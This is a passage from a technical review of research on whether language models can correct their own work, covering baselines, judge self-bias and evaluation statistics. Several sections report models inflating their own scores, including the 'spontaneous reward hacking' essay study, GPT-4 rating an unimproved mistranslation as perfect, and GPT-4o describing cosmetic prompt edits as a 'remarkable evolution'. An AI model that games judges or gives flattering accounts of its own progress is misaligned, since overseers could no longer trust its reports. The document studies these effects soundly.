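The repairs in the 0.6 example are a case of regression to the mean. Cases selected because they went badly tend to go better the next time, even without treatment, since part of the bad result was bad luck. A failed draft may come from a model that usually solves the problem, so if a developer revises only the failed drafts, some will succeed because the model has had another try.

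How often this happens depends on the tasks. In the example, every task had a 60% chance of success. Suppose instead that the model succeeds 90% of the time on half the tasks and 30% of the time on the other half. The first drafts are still right 60% of the time, but a second try at the failures raises accuracy to 75%, not 84%, because most of the failures are hard tasks, which the model tends to fail again. If the model always gives the same answer to a question, a second try fixes nothing. The HotPotQA baselines in *Reflexion* seem to have been close to this case.

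Researchers therefore need to measure how often repairs happen by chance, which they can do with a fresh redraft. The model answers the same task again from the original prompt, with the same settings, but without seeing the draft or any feedback. The same rule must decide which drafts are replaced, so if the revision loop acts only on drafts that fail a test, only those drafts should be redrafted.

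Suppose the loop repairs 30 of the 80 failed drafts in the running example and redrafting repairs 24, with 18 tasks repaired by both. Compared with the original drafts, the loop has 30 repairs and no breaks, which looks like overwhelming evidence of improvement. Compared with redrafting, the loop solves 12 tasks that redrafting does not and misses six that redrafting solves. The exact one-sided p-value for this second comparison is 0.12, so the experiment would be only weak evidence that the feedback helped.

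Redrafting every task, whether the first draft was right or wrong, helps test whether revision does more than resample. The draft and redraft are two samples from the same process, so repairs and breaks are equally likely and the average gain is zero. In the 0.6 example there would be about 48 of each. If a loop revises all its drafts without access to the truth and still makes significantly more repairs than breaks, resampling alone does not explain the difference.

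### The same budget and the same instructions

Revision uses more compute than a single answer. A full run of Self-Refine with four rounds needs up to nine model calls: one for the draft, four for feedback and four for revisions. A matched-compute baseline uses the same number of calls or tokens differently.

For questions with a short final answer, the usual baseline is a majority vote over independent attempts, also called self-consistency. On a two-choice task, if each attempt is right with probability 0.6, the majority of three is right with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 64.8%. With five attempts, this rises to 68.3%. A loop that makes three calls and reaches 64% therefore beats a single answer but not voting. But if each attempt is right only 40% of the time, a vote of three lowers accuracy to 35.2%.

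Huang and colleagues applied this test to multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model criticise each other's answers. Three copies of GPT-3.5 debated the 1,319 GSM8K test problems for two rounds, producing nine responses per problem. Debate raised accuracy from 76.7% for a single answer to 83.0%, but a majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%. Earlier work had compared debate with a vote over only three answers, which scored 82.5%, so debate had looked slightly better.

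*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar comparison for programming. In its loop, a model writes one or more programs and runs them on the tests supplied with the task. If every program fails, the model explains the error and writes a repaired version. The baseline writes the same total number of programs independently and succeeds if any of them passes. Stopping at the first success is legitimate because the tests are part of the task and both methods can use them. But the same tests determine the final score, so the results don't show whether the programs would pass tests the model had not seen.

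The advantage of repair over writing new programs depended on how the model divided its attempts between drafts and repairs. On 300 programming problems from APPS, GPT-4 did best by writing many drafts and repairing each once. Ten drafts with one repair each had a pass rate 1.05 times that of 20 independent programs, while two drafts with ten repairs each had a pass rate 0.97 times that of 22 independent programs. Olausson and colleagues suggest that a varied set of drafts is more likely to include one that is nearly right. They found larger gains on harder problems, up to 34% for GPT-3.5 on competition-level tasks, but could not reliably predict when repair would do better. Easier tasks are easier both to repair and to solve from scratch.

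An incomplete first prompt can also give revision an unfair advantage. On a task that required using 20 to 30 given words, Madaan and colleagues reported that ChatGPT improved from 44% to 67%. Huang and colleagues reran the same prompts and found a rise from 53.0% to 61.1%, but they noticed that the feedback prompt explained the requirements more fully than the initial prompt did. When they put the fuller instructions in the initial prompt, a single call scored 81.8% and revision lowered the score to 75.1%, so the earlier gains had come mainly from explaining the task better.

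The same doubt applies to Zhang's 25.5-point gain for Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics, described earlier. According to his figures, the first drafts were right on only about 17% of the problems, so a better initial prompt might have achieved much of the gain without a second pass.

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey of the field, separates two questions that need different experiments. The first is whether a model can correct itself using only its own capabilities, and a fair test of this must exclude true answers, tools and feedback from other sources. The second is whether a system with external information can improve on the best initial answer available, and testing this requires a strong first prompt. An experiment that gives a model test results and compares its revision with a carelessly prompted draft cannot answer either question.

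The survey found no earlier work showing successful self-correction on general tasks with feedback from a prompted model alone. It found that self-correction works well with reliable external feedback, that large-scale fine-tuning (further training of the model's weights) can make it possible, and that a few tasks are exceptionally suited to it. One such task is writing a text that must contain 30 given words, because checking for the words is easier than writing the text.

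### Whether a model can tell which answers are wrong

Revision without outside help can work only if a model judges its answers better than it produces them. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Self-[In]Correct*. A model answered each question several times and then chose the answer it judged best. The researchers compared that answer's score with the score of one picked at random from the same set, so neither method could benefit from better drafts.

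In 54 of 56 combinations of model and task, the model's choice was not significantly better than a random pick. For the tasks with right-or-wrong scores, Jiang and colleagues used a one-sided McNemar test. Their null hypothesis was that the model's choice was no better than random, and failing to reject it is not evidence that it is true. Both exceptions came from TriviaQA, which had 17,944 questions, enough for the test to detect very small differences, while one of the other tasks had only 160. The strongest models in the study, including GPT-4-Turbo, chose slightly better than chance on nearly every task. Any advantage therefore seems to have been small and to have grown with the strength of the model.

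Even a real ability to detect errors may be too weak to improve accuracy. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) asked ten models to classify texts or answer multiple-choice questions, then challenged each answer with a phrase such as "Are you sure?". On average, models changed 46% of their answers and accuracy fell by 17 points. Yet every model changed its wrong answers more often than its right ones. GPT-4, for example, changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones.

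GPT-4 still lost accuracy because 88.4% of its initial answers were right, so it had far more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to fix. It changed 30.3% of its wrong answers, which would have added 3.5 points (11.6% × 30.3%) if every change had produced a right answer. It also changed 10.4% of its right answers, which removed 9.2 points (88.4% × 10.4%). Accuracy therefore had to fall by at least about 5.7 points, and the reported loss was 6.4. At that starting accuracy, GPT-4 would have had to change wrong answers at least 7.6 times as often as right ones to avoid losing accuracy.

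The wording of the challenge also mattered. "Are you sure?" reduced accuracy by 8.1 points, while "I don't think so, are you sure?" reduced it by 22.9. An instruction to find problems in an answer may put similar pressure on a model, even if there are none. Huang and colleagues suspected this happened on CommonSenseQA, where the wrong options often look relevant and the review prompt may push the model towards one. These models date from 2023, and newer ones may be less easily swayed, but anyone who tests a revision prompt should still count how many correct answers it changes.

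### What outside feedback adds

When a model reviews its own answer, it works from the same training and question that led to the mistake. Running a program supplies information the model did not have, which can help identify which drafts need changing and how to change them.

The first kind of help can account for a large gain by itself. Suppose a model in the running example corrects 30% of the wrong drafts it rewrites and spoils 30% of the right ones. If its own review flags 40 of the 80 wrong drafts and 40 of the 120 right ones, it makes 12 repairs and 12 breaks, for no gain. If a test suite flags 70 wrong drafts and no right ones, the same model, with the same skill at rewriting, makes 21 repairs and no breaks, for a gain of 10.5 points.

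This signal was poor in some of Shinn and colleagues' programming experiments. Their agent wrote its own unit tests, so the feedback came from running code, but the model decided what the code should do. On HumanEval, 1.4% of the programs that passed these tests were wrong. On MBPP, 16.3% of the programs that passed were wrong, and 59% of those that failed were right. The agent therefore accepted many bad programs on MBPP and spent much of its effort rewriting good ones, which may explain why MBPP was the set where it lost accuracy.

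They also tested the method with parts removed on 50 difficult Rust programming problems. The plain model solved 60%. With notes but no tests it solved 52%, with tests but no notes 60%, and with both 68%. This suggests that the agent needs to know both that it has failed and why, but the 52% and 68% results each differ from the plain model's by only four problems. Even if the full method repaired four problems and broke none, the exact p-value would be 0.0625.

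Olausson and colleagues isolated the second kind of help more convincingly. All the programs in their comparison had already failed, so the only task was to fix them. When GPT-4 used its own explanations of the errors, 33.3% of its repaired programs passed. When human programmers wrote the explanations, 52.6% did. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, also did better with explanations from GPT-4 than with its own, at every budget. These results show that the weakness is in diagnosing the errors, but a system that uses a stronger model's feedback is no longer improving itself.

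Madaan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by reading 35 cases in which Self-Refine failed to improve an output. The feedback misidentified the error's location in 33% of these cases, and the suggested fix was unsuitable in 61%. The model mishandled good feedback in only 6%.

### Results for newer models

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a peer-reviewed conference paper, tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including mathematics, law and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria, and an answer passes only if GPT-4.1, the judge, finds that it meets them all. In unguided revision, the model can revise its first answer up to four times and decides when to stop. In guided revision, it is told which criteria its last answer failed. The table gives the percentage of answers that passed.

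| Model | First answer | After unguided revision | After guided revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4 | 21.8 | 95.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.9 | 25.5 | 88.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 91.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |

No model gained more than 2.6 points without guidance, and most lost a little. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points, or a net 18 problems. By the large-sample formula, that gain would be significant at the one-sided 5% level only if fewer than about 120 problems had switched between passing and failing. The strict pass rule could also hide some real improvement, since an answer that goes from meeting six criteria to meeting nine still fails.

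The guided results show how well models follow corrections, but they don't measure self-correction, because the feedback comes from the same checklist and judge that determine the score. Lee and colleagues also gave two of the models the whole checklist after the first answer, without saying which criteria they had failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score then rose from 29.5% to 75.8%, and Llama-3.1-70B's from 4.7% to 48.2%. Much of the difficulty was therefore that the models didn't know the criteria. As with the word-inclusion task, a fair baseline for this condition would put the checklist in the first prompt.

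Results varied somewhat by field. Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points on law without guidance, or about 11 of roughly 140 problems. With so many models and fields to compare, a few differences of this size could arise by chance. Lee and colleagues also report that Claude Sonnet 4 improved by 13.4 points on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, but that is only about four of the test's 30 problems.

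Many of these models are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer and often check and correct it on the way. Their first answer already includes those corrections, so the small unguided gains don't imply that the models never notice their mistakes. DeepSeek-R1, for example, used 69.7% fewer reasoning tokens (the units of text a model produces) after its first turn, and mostly confirmed that its existing answer was consistent. The benchmark measures only what another turn adds. It also covers models released up to 2025, so it can't show whether later models do better.

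Programming allows a more direct comparison between a model's own criticism and outside feedback. *Reassessing One-Round Test-Time Refinement for Code Generation* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, compares one round of Self-Refine with one round of Self-Debug, which uses the results of running the program. Both methods revise the same initial program for each task, so neither can benefit from a better starting draft. The experiment covers all 21 combinations of seven models and three sets of Python problems.

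Self-Debug raised accuracy in 16 of 21 combinations, by up to 9.57 points, and made no difference in the other five. Self-Refine lowered accuracy in 16, by up to 8.07 points, and raised it in four. The results differ because Self-Debug rarely broke a program that was already right, while Self-Refine often broke more programs than it repaired. Self-Refine also used more extra tokens than Self-Debug. The difference between the methods is consistent, although the combinations share models and problems and so are not 21 independent trials.

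*One Step Forward, Two Steps Back*, listed on the website of the machine-learning conference ICLR, reports the same failure on LiveCodeBench, another set of programming problems. Models reviewing working code reported flaws that did not exist, and the model that wrote the code introduced real bugs while trying to fix those supposed flaws. Using a smaller, cheaper model as the reviewer made this worse. It also raised the total cost, because the false complaints led to more rounds of revision.

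Tests could give Self-Debug its advantage in two ways. The error messages may show the model how to repair a program, or the test results may just ensure that working programs are left unchanged while the others get a second try. Counts of repairs and breaks cannot separate these explanations. Having the model redraft only the programs that failed the same tests, without seeing the error messages, would separate them.

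## When the judge's score rises and human ratings do not: findings since 2024

Revision loops for essays, business reports and other open-ended work tend to rely on a model judge, often the same model that wrote the draft. Since 2024, researchers have compared these judges' scores with human ratings over several rounds of revision. In some experiments, the judge's scores kept rising while the human ratings stayed level or fell, although nobody had tried to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

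### How a score can rise without a gain

A judge's score S for a text is the text's true quality, Q, plus the judge's error on that text, E. When a system turns a draft (1) into a revision (2), the score changes by

S₂ − S₁ = (Q₂ − Q₁) + (E₂ − E₁).

The first bracket is the gain. If the judge overrates both versions by the same amount, the errors cancel, so the comparison is wrong only when revision changes the error.

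Selection alone can raise the judge's score without any improvement in quality. Many loops keep a revision only if it scores higher than the version before it. Suppose a model writes a draft and ten revisions of exactly equal quality, and the judge's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one mark. The loop keeps the version the judge overrated most, and that version's score is too high by about 1.6 marks on average. Scoring it again would remove this inflation, since the new errors would average zero.

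Feedback can also change the error in a judge's scores. If a judge overrates ornate prose, its feedback will favor more of it, and the score will rise as the writer adds it. Having the same judge score the text again doesn't help, because it will overrate the prose again. The risk is greater when one model both writes and judges, since it may tend to write the kind of text it overrates.

### Self-bias over ten rounds of revision

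Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured how far six models overrated their own work. Their first statistic, bias, is the model's score minus the true score, averaged over n outputs:

Bias = (1/n) Σ (model's score − true score).

A positive value means that the model overrates itself. But large overestimates of a few outputs can cancel small underestimates of many, so the second statistic, distance skewness, measures how lopsided the errors are around zero. For errors x₁ to xₙ it is

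dSkew = 1 − Σ|xᵢ − xⱼ| / Σ|xᵢ + xⱼ|,

where both sums run over all pairs. It is 0 when the errors are symmetric around zero and 1 when they all have the same non-zero value. Four errors of −1 and one of +4, for example, have an average of zero but a skewness of 1 − 40/64, or 0.375.

The models translated 100 sentences from each of four languages (Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo) into English. They also wrote 100 texts that each had to include about 30 given words, and solved 100 mathematics problems. A program could determine the true score on the last two tasks. For translation, the researchers estimated the true score with BLEURT, an automatic metric that compares a translation with a reference version. They converted the result to the scale of a human marking scheme that deducts one point for a minor error and five for a major one, down to a minimum of −25.

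Bias grew over the rounds on all three tasks. In translation, GPT-4 and Gemini were less biased than the other models, but their bias grew too. To check BLEURT, a graduate student marked 50 Yoruba translations from each of three models, before revision and after ten rounds. The table compares the student's average marks with the models' own.

| Model | Human mark, draft | Human mark, round 10 | Own mark, draft | Own mark, round 10 |
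|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −15.0 | −15.1 | −6.92 | −0.52 |
| GPT-3.5 | −22.2 | −21.9 | −2.61 | −0.03 |
| Gemini | −17.3 | −18.3 | −8.92 | −0.72 |

GPT-4 scored its revisions as nearly free of errors, while the student saw no improvement. GPT-4's bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points. GPT-3.5's bias rose by only about two points, but it had little room to grow because the model had rated its first drafts as nearly perfect. A single rater is a weak standard, but inconsistent marking is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

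One of the sentences was about mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4's draft reversed the change, describing healthy rats that had developed diabetes, and both GPT-4 and the human rater scored it −11. Over two revisions, GPT-4 replaced "At this point" with "Presently" and made a few similar substitutions. It then gave the result a perfect 0, while the human score was still −11.

Some of the growth in bias probably comes from selection, because the loop kept a revision only when the model's own score improved. In another experiment, without revision, Xu and colleagues had each of three models write several independent translations and pick the one it rated highest. As the number of translations rose from 1 to 32, Llama-2-7B's bias rose from 8.75 to 20.9, and the other two models' biases also increased. Choosing among more candidates by a faulty score can therefore produce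 much of the growth in bias.

The models also seem biased towards text in their own style. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini paraphrased another system's translations without trying to improve them, and all three overrated the paraphrases more than the originals. BLEURT scored the paraphrases lower, but it rewards similarity to a reference translation, so it may penalise harmless rewording.

Revision did make the translations more fluent and easier to understand, as measured by another automatic metric. A reader who doesn't know Yoruba could easily mistake those gains for accuracy. On the word-inclusion task, the share of GPT-3.5's texts that contained every required word rose from about 2% to 20% by the fifth round. GPT-3.5's own estimate of its progress rose much faster, so self-bias can grow even while the work gets better.

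For the mathematics problems, the researchers replaced the model's self-assessment with a majority vote over ten fresh solutions from the same model, but bias still increased. Such a vote can reinforce a model's most common mistake. Translation quality improved consistently when an outside program with access to the reference translation marked the location, type and severity of each error. BLEURT scored the results against the same reference, so this improvement, like the guided gains in *RefineBench*, is not self-correction.

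### The same judge inside and outside the loop

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, separated the errors a judge makes on any text from those that arise inside a revision loop. They started with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. A model acting as judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, and the same model acting as author rewrote it. Five rounds produced a sequence of six versions, including the original. The researchers ran this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 under four settings that varied how much of the earlier dialogue each role could see, giving 92 sequences per model.

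Three referees marked the essays using the same rubric.

| Referee | Saw earlier rounds | Guided the revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Judge inside the loop | Yes | Yes |
| Same model outside the loop | No | No |
| Human raters | No | No |

The human raters were 23 native English speakers with a background in the humanities, and three of them marked each version. No rater saw two versions from the same sequence, so no rater could reward an essay just because it had changed.

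With GPT-3.5, the judge inside the loop and the human raters gave the original essays similar marks. The inside judge then marked the revised essays much higher than the humans did, and the human marks fell in the last round. The outside judge's marks stayed close to the human marks. Both judges used the same model and rubric, so something about taking part in the loop, rather than a general tendency of GPT-3.5 to overrate such essays, must have raised the inside judge's marks.

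The inside judge had both seen the earlier rounds and asked for the changes it was marking, so comparing it with the outside judge doesn't separate the effects of these two differences. It might have given credit for following its advice whether or not the advice was good. The gap between the outside judge and the human raters is easier to interpret because neither had seen the dialogue or guided the author. It measures how a model's marks differ from people's on the finished text.

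The author and the judge could each see either one or three previous rounds, which gave four settings. The inside judge's marks clearly diverged from the human marks when both roles saw the same number of rounds, and more so with three rounds than with one. The gap was not statistically significant when one role saw more rounds than the other. The amount of context can't explain this pattern, because the mismatched settings gave one role more context than the setting where both saw one round.

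Pan and colleagues suggest that, as the shared dialogue grows, the author and judge start to misread the rubric in the same ways. Their instructions differ, but most of the text they read is the same. The idea is plausible but needs more evidence. Each setting had only 23 essays, and finding a significant gap in one setting but not in another does not establish that the settings differ. The same model always played both roles, so the experiment also can't show whether using a different model as judge would have prevented the problem.

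The rubric had separate marks for grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style. With GPT-3.5, the judge's marks rose on all four, but human marks kept pace only on grammar and punctuation. On the other three, which are more subjective, human marks levelled off after one round or fell in the last few. The revisions therefore brought a real but narrow improvement.

GPT-4's judge also gave inflated scores, but the human ratings lagged in the middle rounds and then rose, rather than falling as the judge's scores rose. Xu and colleagues found something similar in translation, where the bias of the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 levelled off after five rounds while that of two smaller versions kept growing. Larger or more capable models may be less prone to the effect, but all these models date from around 2023, so the size of the gaps is weak evidence about current systems.

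Hiding the earlier dialogue from the judge is an easy precaution, but the translation results suggest that it isn't enough. Xu and colleagues' models saw only the latest version of a translation when they scored it, yet their bias still grew. Two differences may explain why Pan and colleagues' outside judge did better. Its scores did not decide which versions were kept, and GPT-3.5 was probably a better judge of English essays than of translations from Yoruba.

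### When the versions become hard to tell apart

A judge can also compare two versions instead of scoring each one. *Refine-n-Judge* (Cayir, Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to produce training data. A model revises an answer and then compares the revision with the previous version. It continues as long as it prefers the new revision, for at most ten rounds.

To see how reliable these choices were, the researchers showed the judge each pair of successive answers ten more times, in random order. It preferred the first revision to the original every time. Agreement with its earlier choices fell to 80% within the first four revisions, and was close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing, when it compared the final answer with the revision it had rejected.

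A loop with such a judge doesn't stop as soon as the improvements end. If the judge accepts a worthless revision half the time, the loop will adopt one on average before it stops, and at least three in one run out of eight. This may do little harm to a single answer, but in a system that changes its own code, each worthless revision it adopts would be a false acceptance.

Using a judge was still better than using none. GPT-4, acting as an outside referee, showed no clear preference between loops with and without a judge in runs of one or two rounds, but in longer runs it preferred the loop with a judge in up to 72.5% of comparisons. Without a judge, the model kept revising, and in the paper's example its answers became steadily wordier.

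### Models that rewrite their own prompts

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models tools to edit their own system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. Each run began with an empty prompt. The model drafted one, tried it in test conversations of its own design, and either installed the draft or declared that it had finished. In one of the three experimental conditions, Stroganov asked the model to create a better version of itself and let it decide what "better" meant.

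In one run of this condition, GPT-4o wrote 101 versions without declaring that it had finished. Its explanation for the fiftieth described a "remarkable evolution", but the new prompt was mostly the old one with different adjectives and section labels.

Stroganov then tested a sample of the changes the models had installed. For each change, he took a question the model had used in its own tests and generated one answer under the old prompt and one under the new. A judge chose between the answers twice, once in each order, without knowing which prompt had produced which. A verdict counted only if it was the same both times. Gemini 3 Pro was no longer available, which left 76 comparisons across five models.

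| Model | New prompt better | Old prompt better | Verdict changed with order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |

In total, the new prompt won 18 comparisons and the old one won 16, a difference consistent with chance (one-sided sign test, p = 0.43). Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with seven wins and one loss (p = 0.035), but its comparisons are not independent because they cover only five changes, with two questions for each. Most of the wins for the two Claude models came from each model's first change, which replaced an empty prompt. Of the six comparisons of their later changes, two favored the new prompt, two favored the old one and two were undecided.

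GPT-5.1's prompts grew from about 800 words to 2,400, and the judge often preferred the shorter, more focused answers from the older prompts. For GPT-4o, the judge chose by position in all 20 comparisons, so a test that showed each pair in only one order would have recorded 20 clear but meaningless verdicts.

The judge was not independent, because it was the same model that had written the prompts. Stroganov ran it once with the old prompt and once with no prompt, and for each model the direction of the result was the same both times. Both answers in a pair also came from that model, so a general preference for its own writing could not favour either. But a model that edits its prompt to suit a particular preference will probably apply the same preference when it judges. The favourable results for Claude are therefore less secure than the unfavourable ones for GPT-5.1, which often rejected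 its own changes when it was the judge.

Each comparison used only one answer per prompt, so a verdict that holds when the answers are reordered may still reflect one lucky answer. Comparing two answers written under the same prompt would show how often this happens. Stroganov searched 631 of the models' explanations, evaluation notes and declarations that they had finished for any discussion of sampling variation, and read every match. No model treated an apparent difference between two versions as possible noise, and none repeated a test to find out. An automated search can miss unusual wording, but the pattern is consistent across many documents.

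### Judges from another model family

In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a judge from a different developer. GPT-5.5 revised 50 abstracts of machine-learning papers ten times each, with instructions to improve the writing and preserve every claim and number. At the least random setting, the first revision changed about 6% of the text on average and the tenth changed almost nothing. Every abstract reached a point where the model returned it unchanged, after an average of 2.6 revisions.

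A text can become stable without improving, so the researchers asked Gemini 3.5 Flash to compare three versions of ten abstracts: the original, the first revision and the tenth. Gemini chose the tenth revision every time. Its average clarity score, out of five, was 4.0 for the original, 4.7 for the first revision and 5.0 for the tenth. The corresponding scores for scientific style were 3.5, 4.1 and 5.0. It gave all three versions full marks for technical accuracy.

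A judge choosing at random would have a 1 in 59,049 chance of picking the last version all ten times, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for the preference, but its cause is less clear. If Gemini received the versions in the order GPT-5.5 wrote them, or could tell which was the original, position or expectation could explain part of the result. Both model families may also favor smooth, uniform prose more than researchers who read abstracts for their work do.

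Cayir and colleagues used four judges, and their results give a rough idea of how much the judge's model family matters. They trained one copy of a small Llama model on ordinary data and another on data that their loop had refined. Llama 3.3-70B, which the paper gives as an example of a model that both refines and judges, preferred the second copy's answers 69.3% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 61.6% of the time, Claude 62.1% and Gemini 64.2%. For a larger Llama model, the Llama judge's rate was 72.1%, and the other judges' rates ranged from 68.5% to 70.9%.

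The judge from the system's own family was the most favourable both times, by one to eight points, but the other judges agreed on the direction. These figures are somewhat uncertain because the paper gives the Llama judge's highest rate as 80.1% in the text but 72.1% in the table. Agreement among the four models also doesn't show that people would agree with them.

### Do authors resist corrections?

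In the experiment described earlier, Guey and Bougault found no clear sign that models reject valid corrections to their own writing, as they might if they favour it. The model that wrote each draft accepted or rejected the correction in the same conversation, while a model from another family considered the same correction in a new conversation.

The 95% interval for the difference in rejection rates runs from 12.9 percentage points lower for authors than for outsiders to 2.7 points higher. Resistance to correction would have made authors reject more, so at face value the interval allows only a small effect of that kind. In 38 of the 39 reasons they gave for rejecting a correction, authors cited a flaw in it, and in the other they expressed a preference for the original. Another model classified these reasons, and the reason a model gives may not be what determined its choice.

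The result depends on which outsiders judged which drafts. Authors from all four model families rejected between 13.7% and 17.5% of corrections, while outsiders rejected between 8.8% and 43.6%. Llama authors appear 28 points more accepting than outsiders mainly because the outsiders who judged their drafts were strict. Having every other family judge each draft would separate strictness from authorship. The experiment used mid-range models because the strongest ones make few mistakes on this benchmark. The corrections were small, such as adding a keyword or removing commas.

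These findings are compatible with the growth of self-bias in the essay and translation experiments, because Guey and Bougault tested for a different failure, rejecting good edits. Every edit in their main test was good, so a model that accepted everything would have scored perfectly. A revision loop can also fail by accepting edits that make the work worse. Xu and colleagues' models did this, or something close to it, when they gave higher marks to translations that had not improved.

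### Combining the defences

A researcher who has to use a model judge can combine several precautions in one experiment.

| Precaution | What it removes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Hide which version is the revision | Preference for a label such as "improved" | Clues in the text itself |
| Show each pair in both orders | Preference for a position | Bias towards a style or length |
| Control for length | Credit for length alone | Credit for other kinds of polish |
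| Use a judge from another family | Bias specific to the writer's family | Tastes that model families share |
| Collect human ratings on a sample | Dependence on model judges alone | Inconsistency among people |

Hiding who wrote a draft is easy, although it may matter less than expected. In a small pilot by Guey and Bougault, models accepted 44.3% of valid corrections when told that they had written the draft and 43.5% when told that another AI model had.

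Showing the judge both orders matters more. Suppose a judge compares 200 drafts with their revisions and chooses the revision in both orders for 60 pairs, the draft in both orders for 40, and whichever text it sees second for the other 100. The judge would prefer the revision in 80% of pairs if the revision always came second, but in only 30% if it always came first. Counting only the consistent verdicts gives 60 to 40 for the revision, and the exact sign test gives a one-sided p of 0.028. This is moderate evidence for the revision, far weaker than an 80% preference would be.

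Length needs a different approach, because a revision is the same length in either order. One option is to fit the model

log-odds of choosing the revision = a + b × log(revision length / draft length)

to all the pairs. The logarithm of the length ratio is zero when the texts are equally long, so a measures the preference at equal length. If nearly every revision is much longer than its draft, though, the estimate of a depends on extrapolation. Sometimes a text improves because it gets longer, for instance by adding a missing step, so it makes sense to report the results with and without the adjustment. The preference can also run the other way, as it did for GPT-5.1's answers.

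The judge from another model family should score outputs outside the revision loop. Also running the original judge outside the loop, as Pan and colleagues did, shows how much of the score inflation comes from its role in the loop.

Only the human ratings can reveal a preference that all the model judges share. Pan and colleagues let no rater see two versions from the same sequence. This stops raters from rewarding change for its own sake, but it loses some of the advantage of pairing because different people rate the draft and the revision. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026) instead had the same people rate the original and two revised versions of a business report. They collected 500 blind evaluations of 50 reports from 100 finance professionals in five days.

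The professionals rated both kinds of revision significantly higher than the originals. A model wrote the revisions, using either other experts' written criticisms or their votes between earlier versions. This is good evidence that revision can raise human ratings when people supply the judgement, but it doesn't test a system that judges itself. In an earlier round, experts chose among three responses to each of 101 questions. A single response won more than 60% of the votes on only 25 questions, so a sample like this needs several raters per text.

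A researcher can compare the rise in the judge's score with the rise in human ratings on the same texts. If the judge's score rises by 1.5 marks and the human rating by 0.2, the judge's score overstates the gain by 1.3 marks. If the overstatement varies between texts with a standard deviation of two marks, a sample of 50 texts estimates its average with a standard error of about 0.28, which is easily small enough to detect an overstatement of 1.3 marks. Statistical corrections for judge error developed since 2025 also start from a sample of texts scored by both the judge and humans.

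## How much of a measured gain is noise: work since 2024

An exact test uses the repairs and breaks as observed. But if a developer ran the same system again on the same tasks, it would write different drafts and revisions, and some repairs would become ties or breaks. Since 2024, researchers have worked out how much of a measured gain may come from this variation and how much from the choice of tasks, and how large an experiment must be to distinguish a real improvement from both.

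### Error bars on a paired gain

Miller (2024) set out the basic formulas in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger population of questions, so the average score on the test estimates the average over that population.

For revision, let dᵢ be the revision's score minus the draft's score on task i, and let d̄ be the average over n tasks. Then

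SE = √(s²/n), where s² = Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n − 1),

and an approximate 95% interval for the gain is d̄ ± 1.96 × SE. The formula works for marks out of ten as well as for right-or-wrong scores. In the running example of 200 tasks, the standard error is 2.0 points in case A (12 repairs, 4 breaks) and 2.6 points in case B (18 repairs, 10 breaks). The intervals run from 0.1 to 7.9 points and from −1.2 to 9.2 points. Unlike a p-value, the interval shows which gains the data allow. Case B is compatible with a small loss and also with a gain of nine points.

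Like the exact test, the formula assumes independent tasks, but many test sets contain groups of related questions. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Miller corrects for this with a clustered standard error, which adds a term for every pair of questions in the same group:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (dᵢ − d̄)(dⱼ − d̄),

where the sum runs over all pairs i ≠ j within a group, counted in both orders. If questions about the same passage tend to gain or lose together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. In scores from Anthropic's models, the correction multiplied the standard error by 3.05 on DROP, 1.88 on a set of mathematics questions translated into several languages, and 1.10 on another reading test. A factor of 3.05 means that DROP's 9,622 questions were about as informative as 1,000 independent ones.

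Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much noisier scores become when a test's problems come from few sources. GSM-Symbolic contains many variants of each school mathematics problem, all made from one template. A model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates with ten variants each. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates raised this to 85%, still short of 95% because ten templates are too few to estimate well how much templates differ.

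If each source supplies m tasks, and ρ is the share of the variance that lies between sources, a standard formula says that the variance of the average is about 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent tasks. When a test has too few sources to estimate ρ, Qiu recommends taking it from earlier results. On GSM-Symbolic, intervals for a single system's score that were widened in this way contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time. In a paired comparison, some of the difference in difficulty between sources cancels, so a researcher should calculate ρ from the gains on each task.

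Groups are easy to miss. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how prompt wording affects model judges, reports that an early analysis inferred the groups from item names and missed them in two of its four tasks. Correcting the mistake didn't change the conclusions.

### Prediction noise and data noise

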